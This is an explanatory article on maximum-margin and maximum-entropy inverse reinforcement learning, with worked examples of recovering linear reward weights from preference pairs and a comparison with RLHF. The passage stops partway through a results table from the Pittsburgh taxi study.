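# Maximum-entropy and maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning as baselines for recovering rewards from preference data

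## What does it mean to recover a reward from comparisons?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, higher for better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function first. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, until the policy collects as much reward as it can. IRL starts with a record of what a person, an animal or a program did, or which of several options it chose, and searches for the reward function that would best explain that record.

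Inferring a reward from behaviour is attractive because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction in The Gradient, uses the example of driving, where a designer would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recorded drives already contain that trade-off. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The survey also repeats an argument by Stuart Russell, one of the two researchers who formalised IRL in 2000, that a reward transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment can ruin a copied policy without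 changing what counts as good flying.

Two forms of IRL from the 2000s have become standard points of comparison. Maximum-margin IRL picks a reward under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by as much as possible. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in 2004. Maximum-entropy IRL, from Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, treats behaviour as partly random, with higher-reward behaviour exponentially more likely. Both were developed for learning from demonstrations, but researchers now apply them to language models, where the data are often pairs of outputs with one marked as preferred.

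### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt or task, with the better one marked. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes both as a person choosing from a set of options and tending to choose those with high reward. The two differ only in the set of options. Someone who demonstrates a route across a room implicitly rejects every other possible route, while someone who compares two routes rejects just one.

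A comparison therefore carries less information than a demonstration. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison cuts the space of candidate rewards in half and keeps the half on which the chosen option scores higher. In their example, a robot has to cross a small grid with a rug in it, and the unknown reward has three weights: for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean, and reaching the goal. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it rules out every reward on which walking on the rug is good. Both paths end at the goal, so the comparison does not constrain the weight on reaching the goal. A single demonstration settles the direction of all three weights.

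However, the demonstration's advantage depends on an assumption about which other routes the person considered, whereas both options in a comparison are observed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the set of options can spoil the inference.

Comparisons are useful in practice mainly because they take less effort. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that users and annotators are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. This is why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from preferences, is popular.

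Yu and colleagues associate IRL with demonstrations and put preferences in a separate class with RLHF, whereas Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF itself as a form of IRL. Phrases like "maximum-entropy IRL on preference pairs" follow the broader usage. The mathematics is the same under either usage.

### Features, weights and gaps

To compute with any of this, one needs the outputs as numbers. A feature vector h(o) is a list of numbers that describes an output o. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of them, the linear reward:

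R(o) = θ·h(o) = θ₁h₁(o) + θ₂h₂(o) + …

Here θ is the list of weights, and to recover the reward is to find θ.

A preference pair enters by subtraction. Its difference vector is x = h(preferred output) − h(other output), and its reward gap is Δ = R(preferred output) − R(other output). For a linear reward the second follows from the first:

Δ = θ·h(preferred output) − θ·h(other output) = θ·x

A positive gap means that the reward agrees with the label. Both IRL methods use the data only through these gaps, but they treat small or negative gaps differently. Maximum margin requires each gap to reach a fixed size, while maximum entropy converts each gap into a choice probability.

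Subtraction also discards information. Adding 10 to the reward of every output changes none of the gaps, so no number of pairs could reveal the 10. As Liu and colleagues put it, only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. Similarly, a feature with equal values in both outputs contributes zero to x, so the pair gives no evidence about its weight, as with the goal in the rug example.

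Researchers who work on language models usually use a model's internal representation of the text as the features, rather than choosing them by hand. This representation has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies maximum-margin IRL to language models trained to avoid toxic text. It defends a linear reward on the ground that each feature has a clear human meaning, so the weights show what the model promotes or suppresses. That would be true of a feature such as a count of slurs, but it is doubtful for the hidden representations the paper used. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) assumes a linear reward over fixed features in its theory, but its experiments put a two-layer neural network on top. Δ is then still a difference between two scores but no longer equals θ·x, and results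 proved for the linear case carry over only loosely.

### Why a single answer needs no planning

Classical IRL is laborious because behaviour unfolds over many steps. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another and earns some reward. Testing a guess at the reward requires working out how a good agent would behave under it, which is a full reinforcement learning problem. The procedure in The Gradient starts with a guess at the reward weights and solves for the best policy under them. It then adds that policy to a set of rivals, chooses new weights that separate the expert from all the rivals, and repeats the process with the new weights.

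Text generation also fits this framework, at least formally. Sun and van der Schaar take the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token (a word or a piece of one). The next state is the text with that token added at the end. For example, the model moves from "The color of the sky" to "The color of the sky is", and then to "The color of the sky is blue". The current state and action fully determine the next state, and only the reward is missing.

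Since the steps are deterministic, one can treat the finished answer as a single action. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner observes a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that reinforcement learning reduces to a contextual bandit when actions have no effect on which situation comes next. Single-turn answers meet this condition because the prompts come from a dataset and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model's completion does not define the next prompt.

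Patel and colleagues adopt this one-step setting, which removes the loop of finding the best policy for each candidate set of weights. To check candidate weights against a pair, one computes two scores and subtracts. The feature totals that classical IRL sums over a long trajectory reduce to the feature vector of one output. Joselowitz and colleagues present the older method, with token-level states and a loop of generated policies, but the training loss they describe compares the scores of two finished outputs, which is the one-step problem.

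This simplification assigns one number to the entire response, so it can't credit a good opening separately from a bad ending. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls such feedback sparse. The simplification is also inexact in a conversation, where an answer influences what the user writes next.

### Human-judged pairs and model-built pairs

The literature uses the word "preferences" for two rather different kinds of data, and conflating them causes much confusion about what a recovered reward means.

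In human-judged pairs, a person reads two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. Researchers usually assume that a hidden reward in the person's head generated the choice, and recovering a reward means estimating that hidden one. It may often not exist in a simple form, because annotators differ and a single reward fitted to all of them need not match any one of them. Nobody can look up the true reward, so the natural test of a recovered reward is how well it predicts further choices.

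Model-built pairs involve no judge. Patel and colleagues started from small language models and trained an aligned version of each with RLHF, using a publicly available toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave each base model and its aligned version the same prompts and always marked the aligned model's output as preferred. This gave 20,000 pairs for each model family. Joselowitz and colleagues built their pairs on the same principle, though they refer in their abstract to predicting "human preferences".

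Such pairs are closer to demonstrations than the name suggests. The aligned model never saw the base model's answer and never chose between the two. What justifies treating its output as the winner is a result that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use for another purpose, to train models on preferences without a separate reward model. RLHF normally rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting from its base model; call the strength of that penalty β. If training reaches the exact optimum, then for a given prompt

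probability of o under the aligned model = probability of o under the base model × exp(R(o)/β) / Z

where Z depends only on the prompt. Rearranged, the formula gives the training reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels from every gap. The aligned model's behaviour, set against its base model's, does carry the reward.

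This extends to pairs. Suppose each model wrote one of two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and we don't know which model wrote which. The odds that the aligned model wrote a are exp((R(a) − R(b))/β) to 1. Labeling the aligned model's answer as preferred therefore tends to favor the answer with the higher training reward. When the two rewards differ by β, the aligned model wrote the lower-reward answer about 27% of the time, which reverses the label. All this assumes an ideally trained model, which real training only approximates.

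Model-built pairs would let an experimenter recover the reward a model was trained on, which may be a poor guide to what people want. If the toxicity classifier penalised harmless dialect words, an accurate reconstruction would penalise them too, and someone auditing the model would count this as a success. If people had judged the pairs, the same penalty would be an error unless the judges also penalised those words. Model-built pairs are convenient because the experimenter chose the training reward and can compare the reconstruction with it directly.

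Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could calculate the reward from the formula without IRL. *IR³* (2026), which uses a form of IRL to look for flaws in what RLHF-trained models have learned, objects that this implicit reward is too closely tied to the model's own probabilities to decompose, whereas an auditor can decompose and repair a separate reward model.

### The baselines and a running example

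A baseline is a simple, well-understood method used to judge the results of a new one. An accuracy of 80% on a set of pairs is hard to interpret without knowing what an older method achieves on the same pairs with the same features. Patel and colleagues use maximum-margin and maximum-entropy IRL as baselines for their own method. Using both helps because they penalise gaps differently, so when both go wrong in the same way, the cause is more likely to be the pairs or the features.

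A small example lets us follow both methods by hand. Suppose each answer has two features, accuracy and courtesy, in that order. In pair A, the preferred answer has features (3, 1) and the other has (1, 1), so the preferred answer is more accurate but equally courteous, and the difference vector is (2, 0). Answers with features (5, 4) and (3, 4) would give the same vector, so neither method could distinguish the two cases. Two more pairs, B and C, complete the data. The true weights are (1, 1), so accuracy and courtesy count equally. The methods receive the difference vectors but not the weights or the true reward gaps.

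| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in courtesy | True gap (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

All three labels are correct because every true gap is positive. C's vector is the sum of A's and B's, so under any linear reward the gap on C is the sum of the gaps on A and B.

Success here means finding weights in the ratio 1 to 1. Their absolute size matters less, because (2, 2) ranks all answers the same way as (1, 1). The weights (1, 0), which ignore courtesy, also put the three pairs in the right order, so ordering those pairs correctly is not enough.

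## How does maximum-margin IRL choose a reward?

A reward function that gives zero to every situation makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. It therefore fits any record of behaviour perfectly, but it is useless. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as one case of a wider problem they call degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

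An IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards that all fit the data. Ng and Russell proposed, as a natural heuristic, picking the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Nothing in the data implies that the expert's true reward has this property, either in their method or in the later ones that adopted the rule.

Yu and colleagues date maximum-margin IRL to 2004, but *Inverse Optimization* (2021) also classes Ng and Russell's earlier method as maximum-margin. That seems right, since the later methods use the same rule and mostly differ in how they apply it when the data are incomplete or inconsistent.

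### Ng and Russell's linear program

The simplest case has a finite number of states, known effects for every action, and a full record of what the expert would do in each state. The task is to find a reward r(s) for each state s. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) restates this problem in a form that standard software can solve.

The value v(s) of a state is the total reward the expert can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

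v(s) = r(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state under the expert's action)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The expert's action in a state is optimal if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Since v depends linearly on r, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The all-zero reward satisfies all of them, with every gap equal to zero. Ng and Russell's program looks for the reward that makes the gaps large:

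maximise: the sum over states of (expected next value under the expert's action − expected next value under the best other action) − λ × the sum of |r(s)|

subject to: the expert's action is optimal in every state, and every r(s) lies between −r_max and r_max

The first sum is the margin. The λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that simple rewards are more plausible. The bound r_max is needed because doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the maximum would otherwise be infinite.

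A world with two rooms, left and right, is small enough to solve by hand. The agent can move to or stay in either room at each step, and the expert always chooses the right one. With γ = 0.5 and r_max = 1, v(right) = 2r(right), because the expert stays there forever, and v(left) = r(left) + r(right). In both rooms the expert's action beats the alternative by v(right) − v(left) = r(right) − r(left), so the total margin is 2(r(right) − r(left)). Each unit of reward added to the right room or taken away from the left room, starting from zero, increases the margin by 2 but adds a penalty of λ. If λ is below 2, the program sets the rewards to their limits, 1 on the right and −1 on the left. If λ is above 2, it returns zero for both.

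This jump is general, since Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a critical λ at or above which the all-zero reward is a solution. In a review of the paper titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vaidyanath says that Ng and Russell advised setting λ just below that point, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. The bound r_max matters much less because it changes only the scale of the reward.

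Even when given the full optimal policy, maximum-margin IRL can choose a reward that is close to the true one but not equal to it. In a 16-by-16 gridworld, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward whose cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of states. The constraints force the true policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the remaining 6% are presumably ties, where another action does equally well.

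### When no reward fits exactly

The program above fails when the expert's choices are inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an animal that pursues one goal after another. No fixed reward makes all of its movements optimal, so the program is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. The researchers divide the record of its movements into stretches with one goal each and fit a separate reward to each stretch.

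Ng and Russell met a related difficulty in large state spaces. There they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of features, and no choice of weights might make the expert's action optimal in every state. They also could not write down a condition for each of infinitely many states, so they sampled some. In Vaidyanath's account, they replaced the strict conditions with a score for each comparison. If g is the amount by which the expert's action beats an alternative, the score is

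p(g) = g if g ≥ 0, and 2g if g < 0

and the program maximises the total. A comparison that the reward gets wrong by one unit therefore costs twice as much as a comparison that it gets right by one unit earns. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same soft penalty and add that the weights need a bound, for the same reason that r(s) did.

This score has a weakness. It keeps rising as the gaps grow, even on pairs that are already in the right order, so the weights grow until they hit whatever limits the researcher set. In the running example, the difference vectors for the three pairs are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), which add up to (6, 2). As long as every gap is positive, the total score is 6θ₁ + 2θ₂. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is (1, 1), which happens to be the true reward. But the ratio between the weights comes from the bounds, and if the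 limit on the courtesy weight were 0.5, the best choice would be (1, 0.5).

### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limited the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), instead of each weight separately. They also had a more modest aim, to find a policy that performs as well as the expert even if the expert's reward stays unknown.

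Maximum-margin IRL summarises a policy's behaviour by its feature expectations. For a policy π, the vector μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. In a driving task, one entry might be the time spent in the right lane and another the number of collisions. If the reward is linear in the features, with weights θ, the value of a policy is θ·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good under every linear reward.

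The procedure makes the loop from the previous section precise and adds a stopping rule:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights θ, with ‖θ‖ at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward with weights θ, add it to the set, and go back to step 2.

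Step 2, the IRL step, maximises t subject to θ·μ(expert) ≥ θ·μ(π) + t for every policy π in the set. Abbeel and Ng point out that this is the same calculation as a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group is the expert's feature expectations and the other is those of the other policies. Each new policy is optimal for the current weights, so under those weights the expert no longer scores higher than every policy in the set. The next round has to find different weights under which it does, and this gets harder as the set grows.

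When t falls to ε, no weight vector of length 1 or less makes the expert outperform every policy in the set by more than ε. This holds for the unknown true weights too if their length is at most 1, so at least one policy is within ε of the expert under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, mixing the policies at random in the right proportions gives feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

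They prove that the loop always ends, and they bound the number of recorded trajectories it needs. For k features and a failure probability of δ, it is enough to have

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 12,000. This is a worst-case figure. In a 128-by-128 gridworld with 64 features, they found that a few trajectories were enough to approach the expert's performance.

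The guarantee does not cover the reward, and Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The algorithm makes the learner's feature expectations match the expert's. Once they match, the learner does as well as the expert under every linear reward, so its success is not evidence for any particular one. The weights from a late round can also be misleading, because they reflect the remaining differences between the expert's features and the learner's. If the learner already avoids collisions as well as the expert does, those weights may put nothing on collisions, however much the expert cares about avoiding them.

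In practice the weights often looked sensible. One of the two authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. For the careful style, which avoided other cars and preferred the right lane, the weight on collisions was −0.077 and the right lane had the highest weight of any lane. When the driver deliberately hit other cars, the collision weight was +0.234. When the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored traffic, the middle lane had a weight of 0.813 and collisions only 0.009. These weights match the driver's intentions, but they couldn't be compared with a true reward because nobody wrote one down for any of the styles.

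### Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng's method requires every alternative route to score at least t lower than the expert's, whether it strays by one step or goes straight through a building. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), which plans robots' routes across a map, instead requires a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from the expert's route. A simple measure of this difference, L, is the number of map cells on the alternative route that the expert's route does not visit. A route with 40 such cells then has to score at least 40 lower than the expert's.

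They also allowed for failure. Each demonstration has a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, the amount by which it may fall short of its margin, and the method charges for slack. In a simplified form, the problem is

minimise: ½‖θ‖² + c × (average slack)

subject to: (reward of the demonstrated route) + ξ ≥ (reward of any other route) + (L of that route)

where c is the price of slack. The first term is the norm penalty, a cost on large weights. Zero weights no longer count as a perfect explanation, because every route then earns the same reward and the demonstrated one misses its margins by the full amount.

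A map has too many routes to list, but for each demonstration only the alternative with the highest sum of reward and L matters. Ratliff and colleagues find it by running an ordinary route planner on a map that gives the wrong cells extra reward. They then shift the weights towards the features of the teacher's route and away from those of the planner's route, shrink the weights slightly, and run the planner again.

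A single demonstration on a satellite image taught the planner to follow roads in a new area. A different demonstration on the same image taught it to stay hidden among trees. On a second dataset, of laser scans, the method was compared with a classifier that learned to predict the teacher's next step directly. The classifier was right for about 70 to 85% of steps, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly.

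Ratliff and colleagues did not claim to recover anyone's reward either. They distinguish their method from IRL because they only try to reproduce behaviour, without assuming that a real reward lies behind it. Slack lets the method accept demonstrations that no linear reward explains, although Ziebart and colleagues later argued that margin methods handle such cases badly. Both classic papers behind the maximum-margin baseline therefore present methods for producing good behaviour, whereas researchers who use the baseline on preference pairs often want the reward itself.

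### From routes to pairs

With single answers the planning problem disappears. A preference pair has one preferred output, in the role of the demonstrated route, and one alternative. Give the alternative a required margin M in place of L, and Ratliff and colleagues' constraint becomes

θ·h(preferred output) + ξ ≥ θ·h(other output) + M

or, in terms of the difference vector, θ·x + ξ ≥ M. If the reward gap θ·x is already M or more, the pair needs no slack. If the gap is smaller, the pair needs M − θ·x. The smallest slack that satisfies the constraint is therefore

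max(0, M − θ·x)

which is the hinge loss. With a slack price of 1 per pair, the pairwise maximum-margin method chooses the weights that minimise

½‖θ‖² + the sum over pairs of max(0, M − θ·x)

Unlike Ng and Russell's score, the hinge loss is flat once the gap reaches M, so a pair that clears the margin has no further effect on the weights. Below M, the loss rises linearly as the gap shrinks, so a pair with a gap just short of M affects the weights as strongly as a pair that the reward gets badly wrong.

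Using the same M for every pair gives up the varying margin that was new in maximum margin planning. An ordinary preference label only records which output is better, so there is no obvious way to decide how large the margin should be for each pair. If annotators also marked how strong their preference was, M could be larger for stronger preferences.

Researchers in information retrieval had arrived at this construction before the robotics work. Herbrich and colleagues published it in 2000 as a way to learn rankings, and it became known as the ranking support vector machine. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) used it to improve search engines, training on logs of users' clicks instead of expert judgments of which documents were relevant to a query, which earlier methods had needed. Both methods use subtraction to turn each pair into a single difference vector,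 so any SVM program can find the weights that put as many of these vectors as possible on the positive side by a margin. Some versions square the hinge loss, which penalizes large errors more than the plain version does.

With a linear reward, maximum-margin IRL on preference pairs is equivalent to a ranking support vector machine. This makes it a good baseline, because the optimisation is convex and has a single best solution that standard software finds reliably, so a disappointing result can't be blamed on poor optimisation. This advantage is lost when the reward is a neural network.

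### Why M needs a scale

The size of the required margin, M, matters only if something fixes the scale of θ. In the running example, the weights (1, 0) give gaps of 2, 1 and 3 on pairs A, B and C, so they satisfy M = 1. Multiplying the weights by 1,000 satisfies M = 1,000 without changing the ranking. Any weights that order all the pairs correctly can be scaled up to satisfy any M.

Researchers have fixed the scale in two ways. Abbeel and Ng limit the length of θ to at most 1 and maximize the margin. The pairwise objective fixes the margin at M and penalizes the length of θ. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the second approach for full sequential problems, with a unit margin and slack for each action the expert turned down, and describes the penalty on the weights as selecting one reward among many that differ in scale. If all the pairs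 can meet the margin and slack is penalized heavily enough that none is used, both approaches give weights in the same ratio.

When slack is in use, raising M from 1 to 10 has exactly the same effect on the ratio between the weights as keeping M at 1 and making the norm penalty ten times heavier. Reporting M without the strength of the norm penalty therefore does not fully specify the method.

### Solving the running example

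Take M = 1 and the objective above, and try a few candidate weights on the three pairs.

| Weights θ | Gaps on A, B, C | Summed hinge loss | ½‖θ‖² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| (1, 0) | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights (0.5, 0.5) have the lowest total of all possible weights, not only of those in the table. Pair B's difference vector is (1, 1), so its gap is θ₁ + θ₂, and for any given sum the shortest weight vector has two equal entries, each w. With only pair B's hinge loss included, the total while 2w is below 1 is w² + (1 − 2w), which equals (1 − w)² and falls as w rises. Once 2w reaches 1, the hinge loss is zero and the total is w², which rises with w. The minimum is therefore 0.25, at w = 0.5. Pairs A and C can only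 add to this total, and at (0.5, 0.5) they add nothing because their gaps are 1 and 2.

The method has recovered the true ratio of 1 to 1, with weights half the true size. The weights (1, 0) also meet every margin, and only the norm penalty rules them out.

Pair C could be deleted without any effect. Its gap is 2, well above the margin, so it lies on the flat part of the hinge loss and small changes in the weights leave its loss at zero. In general, the solution is a weighted sum of difference vectors,

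θ = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

where each α lies between 0 and the price of slack, here 1. A pair whose gap is above M gets an α of 0, and a pair whose gap is below M gets the full 1. A pair exactly at M can get anything in between. The pairs with α above 0 are the support vectors, and they alone determine the answer. Here θ is 0.5 × (1, 1), so B is the only support vector. Pair A sits exactly on the margin but its α is 0, so one could delete A as well as C and still get (0.5, 0.5).

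With the same three correct labels, the learned weights depend on the scale of M. With M = 2 the solution doubles to (1, 1). With M = 10 it becomes (3, 1), which makes accuracy count three times as much as courtesy. Meeting a margin of 10 on every pair would require weights of (5, 5), giving an objective of 25. Accepting slack lowers the objective to 15 at (3, 1), where the gaps are 6, 4 and 10. A and B both fall short of the margin, so each has an α of 1, and the weights are the sum of their difference vectors.

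The correct ratio at M = 1 is also partly luck, because B's difference vector points in the same direction as the true weights. If the answers in B had differed by only 0.5 in courtesy, the vector would have been (1, 0.5) and the label would still have been correct, but the solution would have been (0.8, 0.4), with accuracy counting twice as much as courtesy.

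## How does maximum-entropy IRL choose a reward?

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argued that maximum margin planning works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This was their main objection to the method. They expected the problem to arise often, either because the person makes mistakes or because the planner's model of the world omits something the person cared about.

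Suppose a commuter takes the main road on six mornings out of ten and the back road on the other four. No reward can score each road higher than the other, so a margin method needs slack to fit these choices. With a required margin of 1 and a negligible norm penalty, it scores the main road exactly 1 higher. It would give the same answer if the commuter took the main road on nine mornings out of ten, so the reward shows which road the commuter favours but not how strongly.

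Ziebart and colleagues also criticized Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning because many policies and mixtures of policies match the expert's feature expectations, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. Maximum-entropy IRL keeps the matching requirement and adds such a rule.

### The least committed distribution

The rule applies to a probability distribution over trajectories, which gives every possible route, or sequence of actions, a probability. The entropy of a distribution P is

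−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

where ζ (zeta) stands for one trajectory and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is to take all the distributions that fit the known facts and choose the one with the highest entropy. Here the known facts are the average features of the demonstrations.

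For example, say there are three routes to work, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway, and a driver's trips average 1.5 miles of motorway. Each of these distributions has that average:

| P(0 miles) | P(1 mile) | P(2 miles) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.90 |

The top two rows each rule out a route, although an average of 1.5 miles gives no reason to. The bottom row has the highest entropy of any distribution with this average. It keeps all three routes possible and makes the motorway more likely by just enough to fit the data. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mention that predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that fit the facts.

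Maximum-entropy IRL maximizes the entropy of the distribution over trajectories, not over rewards. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey say this explicitly in an extended abstract also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but later descriptions are often looser. Patel and colleagues, for instance, describe the principle as a way of choosing among reward functions that fit the demonstrations. The method returns a single set of weights rather than a distribution over rewards, so it does not indicate how uncertain those weights are. Bayesian IRL does compute such a distribution, but Gleave and Toyer note that it is hard to scale and that researchers had only shown it working in relatively simple environments.

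### Where the reward comes from

No reward appears in the problem as stated so far. Let h(ζ) be the total features along trajectory ζ. The problem is then

maximise: −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to: Σ P(ζ) h(ζ) = the average features of the demonstrations, and Σ P(ζ) = 1

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Let θ be the list of prices for the features and ν the price for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

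−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·h(ζ) + ν = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·h(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·h(ζ))

The partition function Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity θ·h(ζ) has the form of a linear reward, so the components of θ serve as reward weights. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and a trajectory with 1 more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. In the motorway example, θ is 0.83 per mile, so each extra mile multiplies a route's probability by 2.3.

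In maximum-entropy IRL, the size of a reward difference reflects how often one option is chosen over another. If the commuter takes the main road on six mornings out of ten, its reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. At nine mornings out of ten, the gap rises to about 2.2. Maximum-entropy IRL can also fit behaviour that a margin method can't, because every trajectory has some probability under any finite weights.

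### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the value of θ. Ziebart and colleagues find it by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Per demonstration, the average log-likelihood is

θ·(average features of the demonstrations) − log Z(θ)

and its gradient, the direction in which to change θ, is

observed features − expected features

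where the expected features are the averages under the current weights. In the motorway example, start with θ = 0. All three routes are then equally likely and the expected distance is 1 mile. The observed average is 1.5, so the gradient is 0.5 and θ should rise. It stops rising at 0.83, where expected and observed distances agree.

The weights with the highest likelihood are therefore the ones that satisfy the matching constraints. When the outcomes of actions are certain, the problem is also convex, so gradient methods can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Because the features match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's performance also applies.

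Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the method leads to a unique reward. The distribution is unique, but the weights are unique only if the features vary independently. If every mile of motorway is also a mile with a high speed limit, the data determine the sum of those two weights but not how to divide it between them. Even unique weights can be wrong, because they approach the true ones as data accumulate only if people choose trajectories with exponential probabilities. Maximum margin lacks this conditional guarantee, since no comparable account of human behaviour makes the reward with the widest margin the true one.

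### The sum over every trajectory

Computing Z(θ) or the expected features directly means visiting every possible trajectory. A driver who can turn two ways at each of 40 junctions has over a trillion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with a method that works through the map in two passes:

1. Working backwards from the destination, give each junction a number that sums up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes onward from it.
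2. At each junction, turn these numbers into a probability for each turn.
3. Working forwards from the start, use those probabilities to compute how often the driver should visit each stretch of road, and add up the features.

This is fast because the many routes through a junction can share its number. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithm, and most software based on it, computes the expected visits only approximately, which the original authors confirmed to them. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards better in their experiments, so a weak result from an older implementation may be partly due to the approximation.

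The shortcut fails for text because the state is the entire text so far. Two answers that differ in one early word never reach a common state again, so they can't share any later computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Applying the original method to a language model therefore requires approximating the sum or eliminating it.

### The Pittsburgh taxis

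Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as over 300,000 segments with 900,000 possible transitions between them. Each route had 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of each kind of turn. They assumed that the same weights applied to every driver and destination.

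The recordings yielded about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded about 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. To save time, they normalised over a set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end.

One alternative to maximum-entropy IRL was maximum margin planning, and another predicted the fastest route. A third, which earlier probabilistic IRL methods had used, assigns probabilities to the choice at each junction instead of to whole routes. As a result, it can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch, this action-based model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route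 a third.

| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
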